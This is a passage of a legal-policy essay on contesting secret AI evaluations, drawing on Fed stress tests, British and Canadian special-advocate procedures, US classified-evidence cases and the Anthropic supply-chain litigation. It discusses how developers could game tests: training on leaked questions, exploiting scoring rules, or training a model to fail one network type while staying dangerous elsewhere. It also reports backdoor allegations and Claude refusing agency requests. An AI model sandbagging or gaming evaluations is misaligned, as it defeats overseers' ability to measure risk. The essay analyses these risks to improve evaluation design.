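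To game a published model, a bank has to buy, sell or hedge something, and the Fed can look for this in the bank's data. The Fed can also use timing to make gaming harder. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reported that the Fed had proposed moving the date of the balance sheet it tests from 31 December to 30 September. If the Fed proposes its scenarios in October, as it did that year, a bank will see them too late to rearrange the holdings under test. An AI evaluator can similarly settle which version of a model it will test before revealing details of its method, but it may have no way to tell whether the developer trained that version on leaked questions.

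Another difference is who has to share information. Banks send their data to the Fed, which can get a result without showing them its model, whereas many AI evaluators have to send their questions to the developer.

An AI evaluator could nevertheless publish much of its method:

- how it writes and checks questions;
- the scoring script, without the answers;
- how it combines the scores on individual questions;
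- the threshold for an adverse finding, and the reasons for it.

Even when the Fed kept its models secret, banks knew the formula that turned projected losses into a capital buffer. The equivalent for an AI test is knowing how the scores combine and what the threshold is.

Some AI tests could come closer to a published loss model. An evaluator might write a program that builds simulated computer networks with different weaknesses, publish the program, and keep secret only the networks used in the test. The developer could check the program for mistakes and train its model on millions of examples. This training would give the model real hacking skill if the networks varied enough, and the test would measure that skill correctly, but if the networks were too similar, the model might learn a few tricks that work nowhere else. A developer that wanted a low score could also use the program to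 train the model to fail on this kind of network while remaining dangerous on others.

Public comment on the method would let developers raise general objections before a test, when problems are easier to fix. Individual appeals could then concentrate on whether the evaluator applied the method correctly. The evaluator would have to allow for Barr's ratchet: in a test of hacking ability, developers would point out tasks that are too easy and keep quiet about tasks so difficult that they hide what a model can do. The evaluator could pay independent researchers to look for both kinds of task.

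Public comment cannot uncover a wrong answer key, so someone still has to read the questions when a developer disputes a score. The evaluator could start with a review by staff who did not build the test, as the Fed does, since this is quick and keeps the test secret. But the Fed found an error weeks after it confirmed Goldman's result in 2020, which is a reason to let an outside expert check the staff's work.

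## Closed hearings and special advocates in Britain and Canada

When a bank appealed against its stress-test result, nobody outside the Federal Reserve read the secret models on its behalf. British courts use special advocates for this purpose. In a closed material procedure, the government shows its secret evidence to the judge and to a special advocate, who argues for the excluded party but can hardly communicate with it after reading the evidence. In some cases the government must also give the party a summary of the evidence, called a gist. Canada has a similar system, but its special advocates can communicate more freely with the party they represent.

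In ordinary civil cases, the British procedure covers only material whose disclosure would damage national security. A test item containing a working attack on a computer network could qualify, but a general-knowledge question kept secret to prevent contamination would not. A court would be more likely to protect that question with a confidentiality ring, which, much like an American protective order, lets named lawyers and experts read the evidence.

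### A closed case step by step

Most civil cases of this kind follow the *Justice and Security Act 2013* and the court rules made under it:

1. The government applies for a declaration that the case may use closed material. The judge must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose material damaging to national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
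2. The government notifies the Attorney General, who can appoint a special advocate. Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office*, a High Court judgment, explained that the excluded party almost always chooses the advocate.
3. Before reading the closed evidence, the advocate can talk freely with the party and its lawyers.
4. The government hands over the closed evidence. From then on, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the party. Under the court rule on contact, *Special advocate* (2013), the party may still write to the advocate through its lawyer, but without permission the advocate may only acknowledge receipt.
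5. The government asks to withhold particular documents, and the advocate argues for disclosing or summarising some of them. The judge must let the government withhold anything that would damage national security, but considers whether to order a summary.
6. The judge hears the open evidence with everyone present. The party and its lawyers then leave, and the advocate cross-examines witnesses and makes arguments on the closed evidence.
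7. The judge gives an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one that the party cannot read.

The argument over disclosure can itself be partly secret. In the High Court's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), a former senior military officer challenged his exclusion from some of the inquiry's hearings. He received gists of some closed material because of an agreement between special advocates for Afghan families and the inquiry's chair. His own advocates asked for more documents to be made open, but the judge ruled on those requests in a closed judgment. She also refused him wider disclosure and a confidentiality ring, according to Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan*.

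The third step would be the most valuable to an AI developer. Its engineers could tell the advocate which settings their model needs and how it formats its answers. The engineers would have to guess what might matter, because they could not discuss the test with the advocate once the advocate had seen it.

### How courts came to require a gist

In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights heard the cases of men Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. The government had told one of them that large sums had moved through his bank account, but it kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism. The court held that he could not effectively challenge the allegation, even with a special advocate. A detainee accused of meeting a named person on a particular date was better placed, because he could offer an alibi without knowing who had informed on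 him.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this ruling later that year in *AF (No 3)*. The case concerned control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. The judges held that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to instruct the special advocate effectively. The government does not have to reveal its sources or every detail of its evidence. But if it discloses only general assertions and its case depends decisively on closed evidence, the hearing is unfair, however strong that evidence is.

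The government had argued that a gist was unnecessary if the suspect could not have answered the case anyway. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, thought a judge could seldom be sure of that after hearing only one side. The Federal Circuit later took a similar view in *Royal Brush*, where it did not require the importer to show that the missing evidence would have helped it.

The government may have to disclose a gist, or summary, of the secret material even if doing so would harm national security. It can then keep the material secret by dropping the allegation.

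In July 2011, the UK Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, decided two more cases on the same day. In *Al Rawi*, former Guantánamo Bay detainees claimed that British agencies had been complicit in their mistreatment. The government wanted a closed trial, but the court held that judges could not order one in an ordinary civil case without Parliament's authority. Under the existing law of public interest immunity, a judge could keep a sensitive document out of a case, but then neither side could rely on it.

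Parliament authorised closed hearings in the 2013 Act. The government argued that without them, some claims would end with no judge answering the claimant's questions. *HM Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* quotes David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who thought a closed hearing preferable in a small number of cases "for all its inadequacies". Lord Kerr had argued against closed hearings in *Al Rawi*, writing that a judge who sees all the evidence is not necessarily better informed, because "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

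His warning applies to the cybersecurity test on which CAISI found that models had received undeserved credit. A judge who saw only the scores from such a test might reach a worse decision than one who saw nothing.

### When the government owes no gist

In *Tariq*, the other case from July 2011, the Home Office withdrew an immigration officer's security clearance after police arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation. He sued for discrimination. The Supreme Court held that he had no absolute right to a gist of the secret evidence, since his liberty was not at stake and a special advocate could test it.

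Judges refused gists in two further kinds of case in 2026. In the first, the Foreign Secretary had declined, on national-security grounds, to help a British woman and three of her children leave a camp in Syria. In *C3 v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*, Jay (2026) accepted that the children were blameless and that the challenge to the security case would depend partly on disclosure. But the right to a gist comes from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers disputes about "civil rights and obligations". The Administrative Court Blog's *Hard core public authority prerogatives and disclosure in national security cases* (2026) reports that he held that a claim for consular help falls outside Article 6.

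In March, Chamberlain refused a gist to Fahad Ansari, a solicitor whose phone police had seized and copied under counter-terrorism powers. In a commentary on the decision, *Policing Disclosure*, Tan (2026) explains that the seizure involved no specific allegation against Ansari and did not change his legal position. If prosecutors later used the data against him, he would have the full protections of a criminal trial. In April, the campaign group CAGE reported in *Fahad Ansari Goes to Court of Appeal* (2026) that he was taking the case further.

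Chamberlain also rejected an intermediate gist for less serious cases. The gist required by *AF (No 3)* is already the minimum needed for an effective challenge, so he reasoned that giving less would harm national security without making the hearing fair. The party therefore either gets an adequate gist or has no right to any disclosure that would damage national security.

An AI developer would have a good claim to a gist if an agency banned the sale of its model. The European Court has long treated the loss of a business licence as a dispute about civil rights, and the agency would be making a specific case against the developer. The claim would be weaker if the agency had only opened an investigation or declined to buy the model.

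### Bank Mellat and other companies

*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) shows that a company can win despite secret evidence. In 2009, the Treasury ordered Britain's financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, saying it had helped finance Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the gist requirement applied, so the bank had to receive enough information to refute the case as far as possible, since a bare denial would achieve little.

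When the dispute reached the Supreme Court, the Treasury asked the judges to read a closed judgment from the High Court. They reluctantly held their first closed hearing and then found that nothing in the closed judgment affected the outcome.

The bank won on two points that it could argue in the open. The Treasury had not warned the bank of the order or given it a chance to respond. The Treasury had also singled out one bank, without a good explanation, for a risk that came from Iranian banks in general. A developer could use published scores to make the second argument, for example if an agency restricted its model but left an equally capable rival on the market.

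The bank also challenged the Treasury's 2011 and 2012 orders. In a 2017 judgment in that case, High Court judge Holroyde recorded that the Treasury had provided gists of some closed material after formal requests from the bank. A developer should likewise ask specific questions rather than wait for the agency to decide what to summarise.

More recent company cases have involved the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the government block or undo business deals. In December 2022, it ordered the investment group LetterOne to sell Upp, a small company building a broadband network in East Anglia. LetterOne's challenge went through a closed procedure. The High Court dismissed it in November 2024 in open and closed judgments, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *L1T FM Holdings UK Ltd v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). LetterOne later lost an appeal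 over compensation, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Court of Appeal rejects Letter One's appeal on compensation* (2025). Unlike Bank Mellat, LetterOne cannot check how much the closed evidence mattered.

Companies also have trouble getting government security assessments when there is no closed procedure. Solicitors Journal's *Gardner Aerospace v Upton* describes a commercial lawsuit in which one side wanted the assessments as evidence. The judge accepted that they were relevant but refused disclosure, partly because they would reveal the government's methods for analysing deals. He also rejected redacted versions and gists, because the most relevant passages were among those the government would withhold. An AI agency might similarly object that disclosure would reveal its thresholds and scoring method. The Federal Reserve's decision to publish its models suggests that a judge should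 ask whether that secrecy is necessary.

### Canada's rule on contact

Canada developed its system in cases about security certificates, which the government uses to detain and deport non-citizens it considers dangerous. At first, a judge examined the secret evidence with only the government's lawyers present. In *Charkaoui* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada held this unconstitutional. The court reasoned that the judge could not make up for the absence of an opposing side, because the person who knew the facts had no chance to correct errors in the evidence. It pointed to less restrictive methods, including Britain's special advocates and an older Canadian practice in which cleared lawyers could question the person even after reading the secret evidence.

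Canada's Parliament introduced special advocates in 2008. As in Britain, an advocate who has read the secret evidence needs a judge's permission to communicate with the person about the case. The main difference comes from *Harkat* (2014), in which Canada's Supreme Court upheld the system and told judges to grant permission liberally. A judge should refuse only if the government shows a real, rather than speculative, risk that the contact would reveal harmful information.

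British advocates can also request permission, but the request goes to the government, which may object. They have long said that they rarely ask, partly because the request could reveal their thinking to their opponents. Canadian advocates face some of the same difficulty, but they are more likely to get permission.

Suppose an advocate reviewing an AI test notices that a model solved several tasks but lost credit because it put its answers in quotation marks. The advocate could seek the judge's permission to ask the developer's engineers whether the model usually does this and whether a setting can prevent it. Government experts could check that the questions reveal nothing about the tasks. Under the Canadian approach, the judge should allow the questions unless the experts identify a real danger.

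*Harkat* also requires the government to keep the person reasonably informed throughout the case, with an "incompressible minimum" of disclosure. If it cannot disclose this minimum safely, it must withdraw the evidence concerned, which may end the case.

### How often Britain uses closed hearings

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) for 2023–24 appeared about twenty months after the end of the year it covers. The ministry published the 2024–25 figures in June 2026. Each reporting year starts on 25 June, and some declarations result from applications made in earlier years.

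| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications for a declaration | 38 | 13 |
| Declarations | 28 | 16 |
| Declarations revoked | 0 | 0 |
| Closed judgments deciding a case | 2 | 5 |
| Open judgments deciding a case | 3 | 6 |

The figures cover only the 2013 Act, so they omit closed hearings in immigration appeals and under other laws. Eleven of the thirteen applications in 2024–25 concerned Afghans trying to move to Britain. Cases involving companies are rare but can move quickly. In FTDI Holding's challenge to an order under the 2021 investment law, the government applied for a declaration on 12 December 2024 and obtained it four days later.

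These numbers do not measure how often special advocates change a result. Even a count of wins would be hard to interpret, since the government may drop a weak allegation or disclose a document after an advocate objects.

Parliament required a review of the Act as soon as reasonably practicable after June 2018. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, began work in February 2021 and finished that December, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013* (2021). The UK government published his findings a year later as *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He concluded that the Act was broadly meeting its objectives but recommended improvements, including publishing details of individual cases, which the annual reports now include.

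The government took until 29 May 2024 to respond, the day before Parliament dissolved for a general election. *Washed-up* (McCullough, 2024), a leading special advocate's account of the delays, called the response underwhelming. The Law Gazette reported that 25 practising special advocates, 16 of them King's Counsel, had told the Attorney General in April that they would refuse new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects. Some advocates were still taking cases in 2025, when C3 and her children had four special advocates between them.

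In October 2025, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the court rules, agreed changes to a draft rule based on one of Ouseley's recommendations. The rule would confirm that special advocates can file their own closed statement of the case, giving them a clear way to raise problems the excluded party could not have known about.

### What special advocates say is wrong

Special advocates set out many of their complaints in 2011, when the government consulted on extending closed hearings to civil cases. They said that the government often disclosed material too late for them to use it properly, that it was nearly impossible for them to contact the excluded party after reading the evidence, and that they had no practical way to call their own witnesses, including experts.

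The court rules let special advocates present evidence, but an expert must have both the right clearance and the right knowledge. In intelligence cases, many people with both have worked for the agencies whose evidence is in dispute.

Late disclosure would make this worse in an AI case. A barrister who received forty hacking tasks, a scoring script and thousands of pages of transcripts a week before the hearing would need a technical expert to check them, and might first have to wait for that expert to get clearance.

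Chamberlain noted that some special advocates have used their knowledge of closed material from one case to show that the government had breached its disclosure duties in another. He held that an advocate who wants to reuse closed material needs permission from the court or from the party that supplied it. An advocate who has seen a faulty test item in one developer's case could therefore ask to use it in another developer's case.

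### The files in Rachel Toney's safe

The office that supports special advocates is part of the Government Legal Department, whose other lawyers defend ministers. In *Tariq*, the Supreme Court found the separation between the office and those lawyers adequate, but an incident in January 2026 showed that it could fail.

Rachel Toney was a special advocate for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Guantánamo detainee who alleges that British intelligence agencies were complicit in his torture. She had done the same job in Abu Zubaydah's similar case, which settled in July 2025. She asked twice for someone to collect her files from that case, but most of the material stayed in her safe. That autumn she used it to argue that the government should search more widely for documents in al-Libi's case, and in December Chamberlain ruled in her favour.

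Lawyers at the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) then pressed for the files' return. Toney suggested keeping them until a hearing in February and said she might ask the judge to decide. At 14:08 on 20 January, a government security officer emailed that staff would collect the files that day. Toney replied 23 minutes later that she was out and did not agree to the removal of her own notes, but the officer had already left and did not see the message.

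Staff at her chambers opened the safe for the visitors, who included a member of the legal team opposing al-Libi. They removed the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. Intelligence agency lawyers had meanwhile discussed reporting her to her vetting officer, her professional regulator or the Attorney General.

Chamberlain found that the visit was lawful and that MI6 had not acted for an improper purpose. But he criticised the government for suspecting Toney without basis, for claiming it could take back advocates' notes at any time, and for sending colleagues of the opposing lawyers to search the safe. He also found that the support office should have resisted, and that nobody seemed to have considered that the safe held confidential papers from other cases. The government returned the material in February under an agreed order, and its most senior lawyer apologised for "a collective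 failure".

Nobody on the government's side had read the notes, which were in tamper-proof bags. Still, an advocate may argue less forcefully if she fears that her opponents might search the safe or report her for resisting them. Chamberlain said only the support office should collect such material in future, and the government promised new guidance.

An AI agency could avoid the problem by having a court or another independent body store reviewers' notes. If reviewers have to work on the agency's premises, the agency should read their notes only for an agreed security check, carried out by staff who are not defending the test.

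### What a gist of a test item would contain

A terrorism suspect can often answer a gist of the secret evidence because he knows what he did. If the government says he met someone in Leeds on 4 March, he can explain that he was in hospital that day. A developer may find a gist harder to answer because it knows its model but not the test, and a mistake in the test may lie in the exact wording that the gist leaves out.

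An agency could summarise a hacking task in more or less detail:

| Gist | What the developer could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| "A network task, which the model solved" | Almost nothing |
| "The model had to obtain a password file from a web server" | Question whether the skill is dangerous; build similar practice tasks |
| "The script gave credit because the model's answer contained the file's first line" | Point out that the first line is often the same and the model may have guessed it |
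| The full task and transcript | Check everything; train directly on the task |

The third gist exposes a possible scoring error without naming the weakness in the server. But it also suggests an easy way to cheat on other tasks with the same scoring rule. The agency should fix the rule wherever it appears before testing another model.

A developer that trains on a gist cannot change the result for a version the agency has already tested, provided one of them keeps a copy of that version. The harm comes when the developer submits a new model. As with expert review, an agency with plenty of spare items can limit this harm by retiring the task the gist describes.

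It is also unclear whether *AF (No 3)* would entitle a developer to a gist of each test item. The rule concerns allegations, and a court might treat "this model can break into company networks" as the allegation and the individual tasks as supporting evidence. In that case, the agency could satisfy the rule by disclosing the kinds of task, the number of each kind solved, the settings and the threshold. The developer could argue that a percentage score is the sum of many small allegations, each of which may be wrong. That argument is strongest when a few tasks decide the result.

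Suppose the agency treats any score above 50% as dangerous, and a model solves 22 of 40 tasks, or 55%. If a court orders the agency to provide gists of five disputed tasks that the model solved, and the agency withdraws those tasks instead, the score falls to 17 of 35, or 49%. If the agency could instead withdraw five tasks that the model failed, the score would rise to 22 of 35, or 63%. The court should therefore decide which tasks need a gist before the agency chooses whether to withdraw any, and the agency should have to show that the finding does not depend on that choice.

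If the developer gets only the broad gist, the special advocate is the only person on its side who can find a flawed task. The court or agency would need to give the advocate a cleared technical expert from the start, along with working copies of the test and the scoring script. The expert should meet the developer's engineers before either the expert or the advocate opens the closed material, because a barrister may not know what to ask them.

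## Classified evidence against companies in US courts, from Ralls to Anthropic

American law has no general equivalent of Britain's special advocates. Detainees at Guantánamo Bay have cleared counsel, their own lawyers with security clearances, who can read much of the classified evidence against them. But when a company or charity sues over a national-security decision, the judge usually reads the classified evidence alone, so nobody on the plaintiff's side can point out mistakes in it.

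Companies have a firmer right to see unclassified evidence than classified evidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relied heavily on unclassified evidence when it contested its designation as a supply-chain risk in 2026. That dispute concerned contract terms and trust, not a test score.

### Cleared counsel at Guantánamo

The most developed American system comes from the detainees' habeas corpus cases, in which a judge decides whether the government may lawfully hold someone. After the Supreme Court confirmed in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) that detainees could bring these cases, Judge Thomas Hogan issued a protective order for most of them. It works roughly as follows:

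1. The lawyer obtains a security clearance, which requires a background investigation, and signs an agreement to protect the information. A cleared reader also needs a reason to see particular material, known as a "need to know". Hogan's order presumes that detainees' lawyers have one for the evidence in their own clients' cases.
2. The lawyer reads the classified evidence at a secure facility near Washington, and writes notes and court papers there on approved equipment.
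3. A security officer manages the documents. The officer comes from the Justice Department but is independent of the government lawyers arguing the case.
4. The lawyer files court papers through the security officer, and the government removes classified passages before the public can read them.
5. The lawyer may not tell the client anything classified unless the client was the source of it. The lawyer can ask for permission to say more.
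6. Government staff who have no part in the case check the lawyer's notes from meetings with the client, which count as classified until then.

A lawyer who reads the evidence can question where it came from. In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), a detention case, the government argued that its claims about a Uighur detainee were reliable because they appeared in several intelligence documents. The detainee's lawyers replied that the claims might all have come from the Chinese government. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit could not tell from the documents whether this was true, and ruled for the detainee. Someone reviewing a classified AI test could ask whether three reports of a dangerous ability were all based on one faulty test run.

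In *Al Odah v. United States* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that a judge should order the disclosure of classified information to cleared lawyers only if the information is material, the lawyers need it for a meaningful review, and no alternative, such as a summary, would be good enough.

A cleared lawyer can talk to the client much more freely than a British special advocate can. A developer's cleared lawyer could still question its engineers after reading a classified hacking task, provided the questions revealed nothing classified. The lawyer would have to word them carefully, because a sudden interest in one file format might hint at what the task contains.

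Criminal defendants get more protection from secret evidence than companies challenging government orders. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask to replace classified evidence with a summary or an admission of facts, but at trial the replacement must leave defendants with substantially the same ability to defend themselves. If the government still withholds evidence that the judge considers necessary, the judge can dismiss the charges. A company usually cannot force the government to choose between disclosing evidence and risking its case, so the government may be able to keep the evidence secret and still rely on it.

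### Ralls and the right to unclassified evidence

In 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small companies developing wind farms in Oregon. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies.

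Ralls had answered the committee's questions and presented its case, but the government had not told the company what evidence it was relying on. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the government must notify an affected party of the official action, provide "access to the unclassified evidence on which the official actor relied", and offer a chance to rebut it. The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence. The two sides settled in 2015.

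The government had argued that Ralls took the risk of losing the wind farms when it bought them without asking for a review first. The court disagreed because Ralls had acquired property under state law, and due process protected that property. An AI developer ordered to withdraw a product it already sells could make a similar argument, but a developer that only hopes to win a government contract would have a harder time making that argument.

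*Ralls* could entitle a developer to the unclassified parts of a test record, such as the model version, the settings, the threshold and perhaps the scoring script. But an agency can reduce what it has to disclose by classifying more. If it classifies an entire test report because the appendix contains working attacks, the developer may receive almost nothing. Executive-branch rules generally require officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, so the developer should still ask for the unclassified portions.

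### Al Haramain and alternatives to full disclosure

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, froze the assets of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity, in 2004. It later designated the charity as a supporter of terrorism, relying partly on classified evidence. In its communications with the charity, OFAC gave only one of its three reasons for the designation.

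In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) had violated due process. OFAC had given inadequate notice and had failed to consider ways to make its use of secret evidence less unfair, such as preparing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with the right clearance read the evidence. The court reasoned that an unclassified summary, by definition, does not reveal classified information. It accepted that neither option would always be possible, so OFAC has to consider them case by case.

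The charity still failed to overturn its designation, because the judges had read the classified evidence and were confident that better notice and access would not have changed the outcome. Lord Phillips had doubted in *AF (No 3)* that judges could often be sure of this. The risk of judges being wrongly confident would be greater with a technical test, because they might not recognise a flawed hacking task.

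A security clearance does not guarantee access either. In a separate lawsuit over alleged wiretapping of the same charity, the government found the charity's lawyers suitable for clearance, but the National Security Agency still refused to show them the evidence because it had decided they had no need to know it. American courts are reluctant to override such decisions, so a developer could spend months getting a lawyer cleared and the agency could still withhold the test.

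### The narrower rule in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, which hears many national-security cases against the federal government, requires less of agencies than *Al Haramain* does. In a recent example, reproduced in Law.co's *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026), district judge Amir Ali ruled against Kamaluddin Nabizada on 26 August 2026. OFAC had frozen Nabizada's US assets in 2022, alleging that he helped a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard sell oil.

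Nabizada asked for further unclassified summaries or for a cleared lawyer to read the evidence. Ali acknowledged that the risk of error is "especially high" when the government freezes assets on redacted evidence. But D.C. Circuit precedent required the government to disclose only the unclassified parts of the record. The D.C. Circuit has said that an unclassified summary may replace secret evidence "in certain limited circumstances", and Ali did not think the government had to provide more than it already had. After reading the classified record on his own, he also accepted that disclosing more would endanger national security.

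Without the secret evidence, Nabizada had to guess what to dispute. He attacked several statements in the Treasury's press release, including one linking him to a banking scandal. OFAC answered that it had based its decision on the oil sales, not on those statements. The judge found substantial evidence about the sales in the classified record. Nabizada might have lost even with full access, but he spent much of his effort disputing statements that didn't affect the outcome. An AI developer should ask an agency to identify in writing which statements its finding depends on before preparing a reply.

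It is less clear whether the government may win when its case depends almost entirely on secret evidence. In 2010, in a case brought by an Iranian opposition group, the D.C. Circuit noted that its earlier decisions on terrorist designations had not settled this question, because the unclassified evidence in those cases had been enough to uphold the designations. A developer would want to raise this if an agency kept the entire test secret and disclosed only the conclusion that its model was dangerous.

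### TikTok and the classified filings

*TikTok v. Garland* gave the courts a chance to rule on secret evidence against a company. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok and ByteDance argued that the law violated freedom of speech. The government defended the law with statements from intelligence and law-enforcement officials. It blacked out the classified passages in TikTok's copies and offered the full versions only to the judges, and TikTok objected.

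The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024, relying only on the public filings. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed the following month and said it had based its decision on the public record, without reference to the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered that evidence. He wrote that secret evidence raised "obvious constitutional concerns" and quoted *Greene v. McElroy*, which the court in *Royal Brush* had also relied on.

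Gorsuch's opinion is useful to a company facing secret evidence, but he wrote only for himself. The Court did not have to decide whether judges must ignore classified filings, because it thought the public evidence, including TikTok's large-scale data collection and China's power over ByteDance, was enough. A court could not avoid that question if a classified test result were the government's main evidence against an AI model.

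### What section 1327 gives the judge and the company

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a specific rule for technology suppliers. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the head of an agency can exclude a supplier whose products pose a security risk. Under § 1327, the supplier then has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the exclusion. No other court can hear the challenge, except the Supreme Court if it takes the case afterwards.

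The government must file the information the official relied on. The table shows who receives it and how the rule might apply to an AI test.

| Information | Who receives it | Possible AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclassified and not otherwise protected | The supplier and the court | Test settings and the threshold |
| Trade secrets and confidential business information | The supplier, with "appropriate protections", and the court | Questions owned by a private testing firm |
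| Classified information | The court only | A classified hacking task |
| Privileged law-enforcement information | The court only | Details of an investigation into misuse of the model |
| Information protected by another law | The court only | Test items that a statute requires the agency to keep secret |

The court reads the restricted material in camera and ex parte. It must keep the material sealed and return the whole record to the government when the case ends. Under the statute, the court may "in no event" release the restricted information to the supplier.

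A court may overturn a supplier's exclusion if it lacks substantial support in the record or in the classified information. This wording suggests that classified evidence can justify excluding a supplier even when the open record alone would not.

Section 1327 does not mention cleared counsel or summaries. A developer could argue that an unclassified summary would not release the restricted information, and that due process may require one regardless of the statute. *Al Haramain* supports that argument, but it came from a different appeals court, so it does not bind the D.C. Circuit, whose own precedents are less favorable to it.

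Some secret AI tests might fall outside the court-only categories. Test questions that an evaluator keeps secret only to prevent contamination are usually unclassified. If a private firm supplied them as trade secrets, the developer could receive them under something like a protective order. The government might reply that another law protects them. For instance, NIST treats its blind data as controlled unclassified information. But some material has that label because of government policy, and it is doubtful that a policy alone would be enough under section 1327.

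### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's terms for military use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) told the company to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

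On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

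Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, adding, "This decision is final." He signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

The government's main explanation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or "backdoors". He thought the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, criticised the Department in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

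Anthropic received notice of the designation on 4 March and sued on 9 March, but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, according to its court brief (Anthropic, 2026).

### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August 2026, ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims. The case concerned section 3252, a defence-procurement statute that covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had no reasonable basis for the designation, and had failed to give the company the process the Constitution required before acting.

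Lin found that Anthropic had a liberty interest at stake, that the risk of a mistaken decision was serious, and that the government had shown no urgency that would justify skipping a prior hearing. The government conceded procedural errors under the statute, which she held were not harmless.

Because Anthropic had the memorandum, it could answer the allegations one by one. It submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on the Department's systems. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The government had no evidence to the contrary and backed away from the backdoor claim. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

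Another allegation was that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in military operations. Michael later said in a sworn statement that he meant a December 2025 meeting, where Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its two restrictions if the Department called to ask. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other control over operations.

She also doubted that the government believed its own account. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which they probably would not have done if they thought the company might sabotage them.

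### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the disagreement between the courts.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
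| Conduct covered | Sabotage, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Was notice afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority thought a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. According to the opinion, Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

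Anthropic presented evidence that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department could not keep using an old one forever. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied.

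The two courts interpreted some of the same evidence differently. In one incident, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem and that nothing suggested the agency was dissatisfied. She also noted that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the operation. Katsas's opinion gave more weight to what the Department might reasonably fear would happen next.

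### Notice after the decision

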